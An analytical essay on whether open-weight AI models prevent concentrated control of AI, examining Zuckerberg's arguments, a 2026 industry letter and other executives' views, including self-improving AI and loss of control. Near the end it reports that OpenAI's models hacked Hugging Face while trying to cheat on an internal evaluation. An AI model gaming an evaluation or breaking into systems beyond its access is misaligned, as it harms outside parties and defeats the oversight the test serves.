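# Open-weight AI models as an argument against concentrated control: what company leaders claim and how the claim holds up

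## What open weights are and what concentrated control means

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and change it. The developers of most of the best-known AI services keep the weights private, so people can use the models only through a website, an app or a paid connection. Several heads of AI companies argue that publishing weights keeps any one company or government from controlling AI. The most prominent is Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, and executives in Europe and China make versions of the same argument. Some critics respond that publishing weights gives too many people access to dangerous tools. Others think it changes little, because power over AI depends on things that can't be downloaded.

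### Weights, and who can switch a model off

A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, using a very long series of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, the developer runs many examples through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs serve the developer's purpose. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) notes in its 2024 report on open models that performance also depends on the training data, the model's design and the training procedure. But once training is over, the weights and some code to run them are enough to use the model.

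The weights are also just a file. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters and uses about 42 billion of them at each step. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), two linked Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory can hold the whole model.

With a closed model, that file stays on computers that the developer or a partner controls. Users send requests through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and receive only the answers. The developer can therefore refuse a request, close an account, change the model's behaviour overnight or retire the model altogether. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* warns scientists that companies may alter or withdraw a model on which a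 study depends. Whole countries can also lose access. *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity* describes companies that block internet addresses from particular places, so that people there cannot register.

Publishing a model's weights takes those switches away for that model. Other people can train it further on their own data (fine-tuning), shrink it or merge it with another model, and NTIA notes that all of this usually takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. They can also run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they ask it. The developer can't recall the model either, because even if it deleted the files from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, anyone who already had a copy could pass it on. In 2023, the French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system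 that has no central server to shut down.

"Cannot take it back" needs some qualification for very large models. Few people will buy the hardware to run 816 billion parameters, so most will rent the model from a company that hosts it. Seven such services offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release. Any of them can cut a customer off, but the customer can then go to another, which is the practical difference from a closed model. NTIA adds that large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal tools such as take-down requests work. A small model on a laptop is much harder to reach with those tools.

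### The steps between closed and open

Openness comes in degrees, because a developer can publish some parts of a model and keep others. The OECD's *AI openness* (2025) lists these parts as code, documentation and data, and counts the weights as data. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of seven large advanced economies, proposed names for the degrees of openness. The table lists the degrees they named and adds closed models.

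| Step | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Service only (closed) | Answers, through an app, website or API | Muse Spark, April 2026 |
| "Weights available" | The weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts some uses | Muse Spark Open, October 2026 |
| "Open weights" | The same, under a licence without such restrictions | DeepSeek R1, from China |
| "Open source" | Also the training code, and the training data or a detailed account of it | Marin, a community project |

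Closed models also differ in how restricted they are. When Meta launched the first Muse Spark, it offered API access only to selected partners in a "private preview". Fortune (2026) judged that this made the model more proprietary than the paid products of Meta's rivals. At the open end, *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* cites Marin as an effort that opens its data and procedures along with the weights.

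Ordinary usage is looser than the G7's. Companies and journalists call a model open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever the licence says, so the term covers both middle rows of the table. Meta, for example, calls Muse Spark Open "open-weight" although its licence carries commercial terms. "Open source" is stricter. It means that people receive what they need to study and rebuild the system and may use it for any purpose. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) trace how the Open Source Initiative, which defines the term for software, extended it to AI in October 2024. Executives very often say "open source" when they mean open-weight. The difference matters for claims about power because a person who has only the weights can run and alter this year's model but cannot reconstruct how the developer made it, and will probably depend on some developer choosing to release next year's.

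### Five meanings of concentrated control

The other half of the argument is vaguer. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of August 2026, Zuckerberg warns against superintelligence (AI beyond human capacity) in the hands of "a small number of individuals, businesses, governments, or AI itself". That phrase runs several different fears together. At least five are worth keeping apart:

- One company's hold on the market. A firm owns the best model, sets the price and decides who may buy. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* describes how a firm that controls both a model and the products around it can use that position to shape standards and make customers more dependent.
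- One government's hold on the technology. A state may direct the companies on its soil, or keep other countries from getting what they need, for instance by restricting exports of chips or of weights.
- One person's hold on a company. A founder with enough votes can decide what the firm builds and releases, however small or large its share of the market. Zuckerberg grants in the essay that Meta is "a founder-controlled company".
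- The joint hold of a few companies. No single firm dominates, but outsiders still have to deal with one of a handful. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes a few large technology companies as gatekeepers to AI in just this way.
- An AI system beyond anyone's control. Here no person or institution holds the power at all.

Open weights weaken some of these forms of control more than others. They work most directly against one company's hold on the market, since rival hosts can sell access to the same model and customers can leave. They do less against the joint hold of a few companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own three of the four places where people can download Muse Spark Open. Downloading the model also gives nobody a vote at Meta, whose founder remains free to withhold the next one.

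The argument is harder to make for governments. Open weights offer some protection, since a copy already on a hospital's server in another country will survive an export ban. But Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that his main fear is an authoritarian state that builds the most powerful models and uses them for military superiority or repression. Such a state might train a model in secret and give it only to its army and security service. Whether anyone publishes weights is irrelevant to that, as Amodei says. Zuckerberg doesn't want power spread evenly among states, either. In his essay, he supports American export controls on chips and wants the United States and its allies to lead.

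Open weights could either raise or lower the risk of losing control of an AI system. Zuckerberg expects many AI agents, each serving a different person or business, to hold one another in check. But if a published model turned out to be the dangerous one, nobody could withdraw it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats loss of control and the misuse of open-weight models as separate problems, each with its own research agenda, which seems right.

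### The argument as premises and a conclusion

Without its examples and its history, the executives' argument is short:

1. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot recall them.
2. Many people can therefore run the model and change it.
3. So no one can deny them its use or dictate what they do with it.
4. So power over AI stays spread.

Hardly anyone disputes that developers lose control of model weights once they release them. The strongest public statement in favour of open weights in 2026 was an industry letter on Microsoft's site, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August. Its signatories concede this loss of control and add that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Amodei, who did not sign, says the same, as does the Singapore Consensus, but they disagree about whether this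 is a good thing.

People who think openness spreads danger accept premises 1 to 3 and see them as the problem. If no one can deny the model to a small business or a dissident, no one can deny it to a person planning an attack either, and the developer's safeguards are relatively easy to remove. These critics can even accept the conclusion as written. They dispute an unstated premise, implied by Zuckerberg's phrase "balance of power", that when many people have powerful AI, they check one another and everyone is safer. Amodei doubts that this holds in biology, because an attacker with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence against it would take years to make and distribute.

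The other argument is that openness leaves power where it was, which disputes the step from 3 to 4. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah West argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that talk of "open" AI tends to overlook how concentrated the industry is. Besides weights, building and running large models takes data, labour, software frameworks and compute (chips, data centres and electricity), and a few companies have most of these. On this view, a person may be free to use a published model and still have no say over the direction of AI. The objection also applies to premise 2, that many people can run the model, because only people with access to the hardware can do so.

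The argument has two more weak points. First, a licence can forbid uses that the file makes possible, so premise 3 may hold technically but not legally. Second, premises 1 to 3 cover only models that a developer has already released. Power stays spread only if somebody keeps releasing models good enough to matter alongside frontier models, the most capable at the time. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their frontier models closed. Nothing in the argument obliges a developer to release its next model, and Meta has gone back and forth on doing so since 2023.

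### Timeline

- February 2023: Meta launches LLaMA, the first of its Llama family of models.
- July 2023: Meta releases Llama 2. The Open Source Initiative objects that it is not open source, because Meta restricts its use, as Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’* recounts.
- July 2024: Zuckerberg publishes an open letter in favour of open-source AI.
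- July 2025: In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg writes that the company must be "careful about what we choose to open source".
- April 2026: Meta releases Muse Spark as a closed model and says it hopes to open later versions.
- July 2026: Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, comes close to the US frontier and, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), sets off the industry letter.
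- August 2026: Zuckerberg publishes *The Future is for Everyone*, and Meta releases Muse Glimmer, a group of small open-weight models that can run on a laptop.
- October 2026: Meta releases the weights of Muse Spark Open.

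## Zuckerberg's case that open models keep power spread

Zuckerberg has made two main versions of this argument. In 2024 he wanted companies to publish their models' weights so that other people could build on them. In 2026 he wants everyone to have a personal AI agent, which Meta would run for most people, and published weights have become a smaller part of the plan. In both versions, he fears that one company or government will get AI far more capable than anyone else's and use it to dominate others.

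### The 2024 letter and interviews

In July 2024 Zuckerberg announced the Llama 3.1 model in an open letter called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He wrote that open source, by which he meant open weights, would ensure "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies" (quoted in TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*, 2024). The companies that sell closed models would then be unable to decide among themselves who gets AI or what it is like. He cited the operating system Linux as a precedent.

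Zuckerberg told the YouTuber Kallaway in June 2024 that some rivals talked as if "they think they're creating God", according to Rella (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg Sounds Off on Developing AI*. He also objected to talk of "one true AI" in the interview, which ITPro's *‘I find it a pretty big turnoff’* (2024) covers too. He expected many AIs made by different people, and said this was partly why he believed in open source. He was therefore defending variety as well as the spread of power, since someone who has the weights can turn the model into something that Meta would never have thought of, or wouldn't have wanted to make.

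Zuckerberg had described the danger more fully in April, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that someone who travelled back a year or two in time, knowing all the security holes found since, could hack into nearly anything. A very intelligent AI could probably find such holes itself, giving its owner the same advantage. He compared his remedy to open-source software, which many people can inspect and fix, with the fixes reaching banks, hospitals and governments instead of staying in one company's products. He thought widely used AI would make the world's systems more secure in much the same way. He worried most about "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI", whether a hostile government or a company.

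Patel asked how open models would stop anyone from causing mayhem with theirs. Zuckerberg answered that someone with a weaker AI will have less success against a system that a stronger AI protects. That is probably true, but it doesn't fully justify open weights, because a published model is equally strong for attacker and defender. Publishing helps a hospital, for example, if the attacker already has a powerful model, as a foreign state might, and the hospital would otherwise have nothing comparable. It hurts if the hospital could have rented a strong closed model anyway and the attacker could not.

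When Patel raised bioweapons, Zuckerberg said he didn't know that they worked like software, and he granted that people acting in bad faith would try to strip out a model's safeguards. But he argued that concentrated AI could be as dangerous as widespread AI, and that people talked less about the danger of concentration. He also said Meta wouldn't publish a model's weights if the model's abilities changed in kind and Meta judged it irresponsible to release them.

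In the July letter, he put more stress on scrutiny, arguing that developers should find a model's flaws sooner when more of them examine and test it. He also argued that keeping a model closed does not guarantee protection, because a hostile state can steal it. If he is right about theft, secrecy may hinder a small business or a university more than a capable spy agency.

Zuckerberg argued in the letter that Meta could give away something so expensive because it makes its money from services. He said its real danger was depending on a competitor's closed system, whose owner could restrict what Meta built. He had also told Patel about the Open Compute Project, through which Meta shares its hardware designs. Suppliers adopted the designs, prices fell, and Meta and others saved billions. He thought improvements by outside developers could bring similar savings for AI models, as The Decoder's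 *Why Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg is willing to give away a $10 billion AI model* (2024) reports. He was willing to release even a $10 billion model, provided it passed safety tests and everyone involved benefited.

The business case matters to the argument about power because published models become outdated. Zuckerberg told Patel that people could improve a released model only so far before they needed another big advance from a developer. Someone has to keep paying for those advances, and a company with a selfish reason to pay is more likely to continue than one with only good intentions. Continued releases depend on that reason lasting. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) points out that by 2026 Meta had built a new generation of models that it could keep private and charge for. A company that sells access to its best model gives up potential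 revenue when it publishes the weights, a loss Meta mostly didn't face in 2024.

### The argument of summer 2026

After a more guarded letter in July 2025, Zuckerberg returned to the subject the next summer with a publicity campaign. Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) describes a video ad that accused unnamed people of spreading gloom about AI. A few days later, on 28 July, the Wall Street Journal published Zuckerberg's *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026). He warned that if only a handful of institutions had superintelligence, they would come to control economics, science and politics, even with the best intentions. He proposed "delivering personal superintelligence to everyone" instead.

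Zuckerberg uses the term "open-source" once in the article, when he cites the history of open-source software as evidence that giving everyone full access makes systems more secure over time. He doesn't mention publishing weights. He treats biology as a partial exception, and wants governments and other institutions to coordinate more on how developers deploy capable models.

The essay that Meta published on 10 August gives the argument in full. Without its examples it goes roughly like this:

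1. People have different values, and what some of them want conflicts with what others want.
2. A single superintelligence would have to put some values ahead of others, so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
3. People and institutions with competing interests check one another, as they do in a democracy.
4. So the safest course is to distribute superintelligence broadly, and to prevent any one person, business, government or AI system from dominating the rest.

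Step 2 is strong because it holds even if alignment research succeeds completely. That research tries to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, which leaves open whose goals those should be. Zuckerberg is right that no technical method can satisfy people who want opposite things. But "benevolent to everyone" is a very high standard that no court or constitution meets either, and people manage to live under both. Step 2 therefore shows that some people would have reason to complain about a single system, but not that the system would be tyrannical.

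The argument therefore depends mostly on step 3. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* (2026) objects that people had to design democratic checks and balances, with constitutions, due process and enforceable rights. Having several powerful parties doesn't create these checks by itself, and without such rules competitors may collude or start an arms race. Zuckerberg can hardly disagree, since his own model is "democratic governing institutions". But he says little about what the equivalent would be for billions of AI agents. His proposals mainly cover the release of models, through oversight by Meta's board and early access for the US government.

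The agents themselves could also go wrong. Casey Newton complains in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* (2026) that Zuckerberg redefines AI safety as a matter of who has power, when the urgent problem is whether anyone can control the systems. Zuckerberg argues that people won't trust an agent with their health or money if it works against them. He concludes that if billions of people are using and scrutinising personal agents, developers must already have solved alignment with individuals' interests. That conclusion seems hasty, because people can rely on a product for years before anyone discovers what is wrong with it. And an agent that serves its owner perfectly may still harm somebody else, a problem that Zuckerberg leaves to unspecified "legal and safety boundaries".

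### What the three thought experiments assume

Zuckerberg supports step 3 with three thought experiments. Each compares a world where one party alone has a superintelligence with a world where everyone has one. PPC Land, a trade publication for marketers, points out that he leaves out the case in between, where nearly everyone has access but some have much more of it than others. Meta plans to build this in-between case, with a free version for billions of people and a "dynamic auction" where those who want more compute would bid for it.

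In the first example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court with a bad case. If everyone had one, the outcome would depend more on the merits, and justice would be fairer than it is now, when one side can often afford far better help. This is probably the best of the three examples, since courts already have judges and rules for deciding between two sides. A tenant who has no lawyer today would gain a lot from a free one, even if the landlord's was better.

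Still, the gap between the two sides has to shrink, or at least matter less; it isn't enough for both to improve. Serious Insights points out that equal software wouldn't equalise money, time or evidence, and that a large law firm might run a more capable agent than the person it faces in court. Courts could also be overwhelmed by machine-written claims and motions, which would favour whoever could pay to check them.

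Zuckerberg's second example is cybersecurity. One person with a superintelligent AI hacker could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use the same ability to find and repair security holes. This assumes that defenders win when both sides have equal tools, which is not obvious, because an attacker needs only one hole that the defender missed. A hospital's systems would also stay vulnerable until someone installed the repair.

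Zuckerberg seems to see the difficulty, because his proposals don't rely on equality. He expects defenders to get more intelligence out of the same model because they will have more compute than attackers, and he expects them to sometimes have better models too. He also wants leading labs to give the government "intermediate training checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training) so that engineers can secure critical systems before the public gets the model.

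This claim of a head start for one side is easier to defend than the thought experiment, but it fits badly with the rest of the essay, where Zuckerberg says the right balance "favors individuals". The compute that gives a government an advantage over criminals also gives it an advantage over its own citizens. Zuckerberg's safeguard is to give individuals their own strong AI, with a private mode that no one, including Meta, can see into.

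He doesn't describe a similar scenario in which everyone has a superintelligent biologist. He asks for humility about biology because there are few precedents. He would rather control physical materials than knowledge, wants new treatments approved faster, and would change strategy if harmful examples began to appear. Newton's objection is hard to answer here because the first harmful example might be an engineered pandemic, which nobody could undo.

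In Zuckerberg's third thought experiment, a single business with superintelligence outcompetes all the others, whereas an economy in which everyone has it is more dynamic and spreads prosperity more widely. He assumes that intelligence decides who wins. That may be true if only one firm has superintelligence, but once every firm can get it, it stops being an advantage, and the winners will be those with more of whatever is still scarce, such as capital, customers, data or compute.

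Zuckerberg himself says that compute will always be finite. Meta expects to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to PPC Land, and a one-person design studio with a free AI agent can't match that. The result could easily be many new small businesses that all depend on a few very large suppliers. Zuckerberg could fairly call that better than a single firm owning everything, but a few companies would still hold control between them.

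In the essay, Zuckerberg defines "superintelligence" only vaguely, as AI "beyond human capacity". The commentary *The Future is for Everyone Meta* argues that this vagueness is useful to Meta, because any feature the company releases can then count as progress towards superintelligence. Zuckerberg's examples include an agent that plans baking recipes and a system that could one day outweigh all other AI combined. Giving everyone the recipe agent would do nothing to check someone who had the more powerful system.

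### Self-improving AI

Zuckerberg takes up that second kind of system near the end of the essay. In 2024 he had told Patel that he didn't think "the runaway case" was particularly likely, because energy and chips would limit how fast AI could improve. By August 2026 he treats it as a real dilemma. Once AI systems can improve themselves without human help (recursive self-improvement), a lab must devote substantial compute to this or fall behind, but a lab that does so might pull away from everyone. A self-improving system could in theory get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, out of each gigawatt. Its owner could then have more effective compute than the rest of the world combined, with a fraction of the hardware.

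Suppose a lab has a share *s* of the world's compute and gets *k* times as much out of each unit as everyone else does. It outweighs all the others combined when *ks* > 1 − *s*, which is the same as *s* > 1/(*k* + 1). If *k* is 100, just under 1 percent of the world's compute is enough. Several companies have that much or could get it. With a lead like this, step 3 of his argument fails because nobody is left who could check the lab.

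He has two answers. The simpler one is that several labs might achieve self-improvement at around the same time and hold one another in check. He doesn't rely on it much, since it would help only if some of the systems were benevolent, and he sees no good reason to count on that. His main answer is that people must direct "the significant majority" of all intelligence towards their own goals. Meta, other leading labs and sympathetic cloud companies would have to build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting most of it to what individual people want.

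PPC Land notes that Zuckerberg neither defines "significant majority" nor explains how anyone would verify it across rival companies. A majority of compute also isn't the same as a majority of intelligence. If labs give 10 percent of their compute to self-improving systems and 90 percent to people's own agents, but only the self-improving systems get the hundredfold gain, those systems supply about 92 percent of the effective total. The plan works only if labs quickly pass the gains on to the models that ordinary people use. Each lab also has a reason to cheat, since by Zuckerberg's account whoever spends too little on self-improvement loses. He wants the labs to watch for harmful behaviour and then "coordinate and adjust", but he doesn't say how competitors under such pressure would do it.

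The passage is about labs, clouds and compute and doesn't state a role for open weights, but they could still help spread power. If the leading lab published each improved model, everyone who ran it would share many of the efficiency gains. Rival labs could also start from the same model, making it more likely that several would reach self-improvement at about the same time. Zuckerberg comes closest to this argument when he writes that the most dangerous scenario would be labs "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves".

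But the leading lab has the least reason to publish its model, and no lab, including Meta, has promised to. A published copy would fall behind as the original kept improving, perhaps within days, and running it would still take a lot of compute. Publishing a system that can improve itself would also give it to people whom no lab or government is watching. Open weights might narrow the gap between the leader and the rest, but only if the leader released them promptly.

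### From weights to agents

In 2024 Zuckerberg wanted to distribute a file of model weights. By 2026 he mainly wanted to distribute a service, an agent that works around the clock for its user, free or "as affordably as possible", on compute that Meta provides. He told Mike Allen of Axios that the way to get both empowerment and checks and balances was to "put the technology in everybody's hands", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026). That phrase fits the 2024 letter more literally, because people would have had the model itself rather than access to a service run by Meta.

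Word counts are a rough guide to how far the emphasis has moved. PPC Land counted 6,542 words in the August essay. "Balance of power" appears 23 times, "open source" 16 times and "personal superintelligence" 12 times. These totals make open source look more central than it is, because none of its 16 mentions comes in the passage that lays out the balance-of-power argument, in the thought experiments or in the discussion of self-improving AI. Nine are in the section on American leadership, where Zuckerberg worries about foreign competitors, and five are in a single item near the end on what Meta will do. Of the other two, one concerns biology models from Biohub, a research organisation that he started with his wife, and the other concerns the security record of open-source software.

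The list of policies at the end follows the same order of importance. Meta's first commitment is to deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people and small businesses, and open source comes second. Zuckerberg calls open source an important force against centralisation and promises to "resume releasing some open source models soon". He followed that up at once with Muse Glimmer, and Meta said it would open a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

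He also opposes restrictions on foreign open models, arguing that such limits would centralise AI and leave people with worse tools. This is the clearest remaining link in the essay between open weights and power. The principle protects Chinese models that compete with Meta's own, which counts in his favour.

The change would probably help spread AI in the sense of getting more people to use it, since a free agent on a phone would reach far more people than a file that few of them will ever download. But it would also make AI easier to take away, because Meta would keep the same control over the agent that any company has over a closed model. Zuckerberg promises that the agent will pursue its user's goals and not Meta's, and that Meta won't be able to see what people tell it in private mode. These may be good promises, but users would depend on Meta to keep them, which they wouldn't if they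 had their own copy of the weights.

Some people who share his aim have made the same complaint. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long argued for decentralised AI, distinguishes a balance of power among a system's users from a balance of power over the system. He compared Zuckerberg's plan to "home ownership in a company town" (Shimabukuro, 2026). Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important, but said that if everyone used AI systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open source (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

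## How other Western executives make the argument

Many other Western executives say that open weights keep control of AI from concentrating in a few hands, but most of them have more ordinary fears than Zuckerberg does. They worry that a few suppliers will set the price of AI, or that a business or country will depend on a company that could cut it off. They say little about anyone using superintelligence to dominate everyone else. The best-known statement of this narrower argument is the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Meta signed about two weeks before Zuckerberg published his August essay.

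### The letter of July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3, the Chinese model that set off the letter, in mid-July. The company charged much less than American companies did for comparable models and promised to publish the weights within days. Shares in Nvidia and other chip makers fell, as Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) reports, and officials in Washington discussed restricting Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, a White House science official, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which means training its own model on Fable 5's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

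On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter in reply. Nearly 200 startups had made a similar plea to the White House the day before, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. The signatories of the 24 July letter ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and defend distillation as a normal technique that the law should distinguish from theft. Shepard (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter never mentions China or Moonshot, but policymakers would probably have seen the connection.

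The signatories argue that when many organisations can adapt and sell the same model, they have to compete on price and quality. They expect this competition to spread to cloud services, chips and applications. They also argue that open weights give customers more control, because a business can keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model to its work and change hosts without losing what it has built. Finally, they see a security risk in having only a few closed models, which they call "single points of failure". A breach or hidden fault in one could do damage in many places at once, and outsiders might not be able to detect it.

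The competition argument has the best evidence behind it. Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase kept its AI costs flat by using Chinese open-weight models, and that the American startup Cursor built its latest model on an earlier Kimi model. These examples suggest that customers do switch, but they are awkward for a letter about American leadership because the competition comes from China.

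The security argument is weaker. If thousands of businesses run copies of one popular open model, every copy has the same faults, and some businesses won't install the fix. Variety protects them, but an open model adds variety only if people change it or use it alongside other models.

The signatories concede that nobody can recall published weights. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength, and that protections should address demonstrated harms. Amodei disputes the assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

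The version that Nvidia and Microsoft first circulated had 25 signatories. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August, and Microsoft put the total above 270 a day later. OpenAI and Google were missing at first but had signed by 27 July. The later list also includes Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

OpenAI's signature is hard to interpret. Days earlier, its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had written that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Latent Space's *Much ado about Open Weights* (2026) also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic had quietly lobbied regulators to restrict open models, especially Chinese ones.

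The letter urges the government not to restrict open weights, but signing it doesn't commit a company to publishing a model. The 270 names therefore show that the industry widely opposes a ban, but not that anyone will keep releasing models close to the frontier. The argument about power depends on those releases.

### Monopoly, dependence and rule

People who warn about concentrated AI may be making any of three claims, and open weights help with some of them more than others.

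- Against a monopoly of suppliers. A few companies could charge too much or keep most of the profit from AI. What matters is whether buyers can go elsewhere. Open weights help a lot here, although several competing closed models would help too.
- For independence. A business or country could lose a model it relies on, or reveal its secrets to the model's owner. What matters is whether it could carry on without its supplier. Open weights do better than competing closed models, provided that the customer has hardware to run them.
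- Against rule by any one body. A company, government or AI system could use superior AI to impose its will on everyone else. What matters is whether anyone could stop it. Open weights help only if they give others something comparable in strength, so a model that is fine for processing invoices may be useless for this purpose.

Preventing one kind of concentrated control doesn't guarantee preventing the others. A French ministry that can choose among three American suppliers faces no monopoly, but it may still feel dependent on America. A state that makes all its own AI doesn't depend on other countries for it, but might use it to rule its citizens more harshly.

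The letter makes the claims about monopoly and independence. It calls for the gains from AI to be "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands", which is a point about prices and profits, and it objects to leaving critical technology with "a few providers". It doesn't discuss the possibility that a government could use AI to dominate others, and it calls for one country, the United States, to lead. Zuckerberg also wants American leadership, but his main argument, that a single superintelligence cannot be benevolent to everyone, is about who rules.

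### Huang and Nadella on the power of suppliers

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wants open models to exist alongside closed ones. "Proprietary versus open is not a thing. It's proprietary and open," he told Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, according to Briski's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*. He objects to uniformity, and told Axios on 21 July that the world would be much more vulnerable if everything became "one single model, one single point of attack".

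In the same interview, Huang called for Anthropic to offer its restricted cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos, to everyone "as a service". Anthropic would then keep the weights and could withdraw access, so Huang evidently cares more about how many people can use a model than about who holds it.

He also told Axios that open models give people a first taste of AI but pose little threat to OpenAI and Anthropic, because many users will keep paying for the better performance and convenience of closed services. He may be right, but then open weights would restrain prices while the same few companies kept the strongest models. That would support the claim that open weights prevent a monopoly, but not the claim that they prevent a few companies from ruling.

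Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, warned in a post on X on 14 June 2026 that a few large models could capture most of the value of AI and leave little for the firms that rely on them, much as outsourcing hollowed out manufacturing towns. In July he added that companies using models like OpenAI's and Anthropic's are "paying twice" (Nolan, 2026, *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*). They pay a fee to use the model, and whenever an employee corrects a mistake, they also reveal expertise that the developer could one day use to compete with them.

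Nadella's remedy is for each company to own the system around the model: its data, its tests of what counts as a good answer, and the record of what worked. The company could then try several models on the same work and keep the best one. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, he said that two frontier models would be enough only if the world were going to have two firms.

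None of this strictly requires open weights, because a company can also switch between closed models. Nadella shared the July letter and supports open models, but he agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that the deepest customisation Microsoft was offering worked only with its own MAI models. A customer who relied on that feature would depend less on the AI labs but more on Microsoft.

### Karp and Mensch on independence

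In June 2026, the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns. Nolan writes that this made companies think about spreading their work across several suppliers. A second closed model would have helped, but the government could have blocked that one too, whereas it would have had much more trouble taking back a model that a company was already running on its own machines.

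Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, describes independence as ownership. In a television interview on 1 July, CNBC's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says 'something has gone completely wrong'* (2026), he said his customers want to "own the means of production", meaning the computing power, the model, the data and whatever gives their business its edge. He claimed they feared handing that edge to the AI labs. In a later manifesto on "AI sovereignty", Palantir told institutions that "controlling your weights is controlling your fate", according to The Next Web's *Palantir’s ‘AI sovereignty’ manifesto is a war on how AI makes money*.

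*Palantir CEO Alex Karp is wrong about the threat Anthropic and OpenAI* (Kahn, 2026) disputes that the labs pose such a threat to most enterprises. Karp himself conceded that a closed model could also work if its supplier would answer questions about what data it keeps and whether it plans to enter the customer's business. A contract and an audit might therefore be enough to protect a customer's secrets, which weakens that argument for open weights. This doesn't affect the case for open weights in an army that must run a model on a classified network and can't let an outside company switch it off.

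Karp is also one of the few executives besides Zuckerberg to ask who should hold power. He asked whether the US Department of War or the labs should control the weights, and whether America would "outsource the battlefield" to the consensus view in Silicon Valley. But his position is nearly the opposite of Zuckerberg's. Moving control from several companies to one government's military would concentrate power further, whatever its merits for national defence.

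Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, sees European dependence as the danger. He told a French parliamentary inquiry on 12 May 2026 that the next two years would decide whether Europe kept a meaningful share of AI's value or became a customer of American and Chinese suppliers (The French Tech Journal, *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*, 2026). He warned that Europe could become a "vassal state", according to Digital Today. He also urged the French army not to let Mythos scan its code, because he thought the resulting dependence would be almost impossible to reverse.

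Mensch told the GTC conference that open-weight models should be the basis of all AI software, but he doesn't treat open weights as enough for independence. He told the inquiry that Europe could also lose control of the energy and computing infrastructure that models need. Funding is another difficulty, since Mistral would have preferred European capital but couldn't find enough, according to comments by Mensch reported in The Decoder. He also said American investors hold less than 30 percent of the company.

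Mistral was nevertheless among the first 25 signatories of a letter about American leadership. StorageNewsletter (2026) suggests that, under that vision, Europe, India and Japan would become consumers of American open models on American hardware. Open weights reduce that dependence, since these countries could keep using models they had already downloaded if they fell out with Washington, but they would still need a supplier for new models and chips.

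### Delangue, Laskin and the leaders of closed labs

Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, had a more immediate reason to enter the debate, because OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that its models had hacked his company while trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. Delangue publicly asked OpenAI to release the logs of what its agents had done, and to commit $100 million in compute so that the Hugging Face community could build cyber-defences with both open and closed models. Defenders need such records and computing power as well as model weights.

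Huang drew a stronger lesson from the same attack. According to Latent Space, he said that closed AI had blocked essential forensic work, while an open-weight frontier model had helped contain the intrusion. If his account is accurate, it is good evidence for the claim about independence. Someone investigating an attack has to examine malicious code and has no time to appeal, but a closed service may refuse to process that code. Closed developers could approve security teams in advance, but those teams would still depend on the developers' permission.

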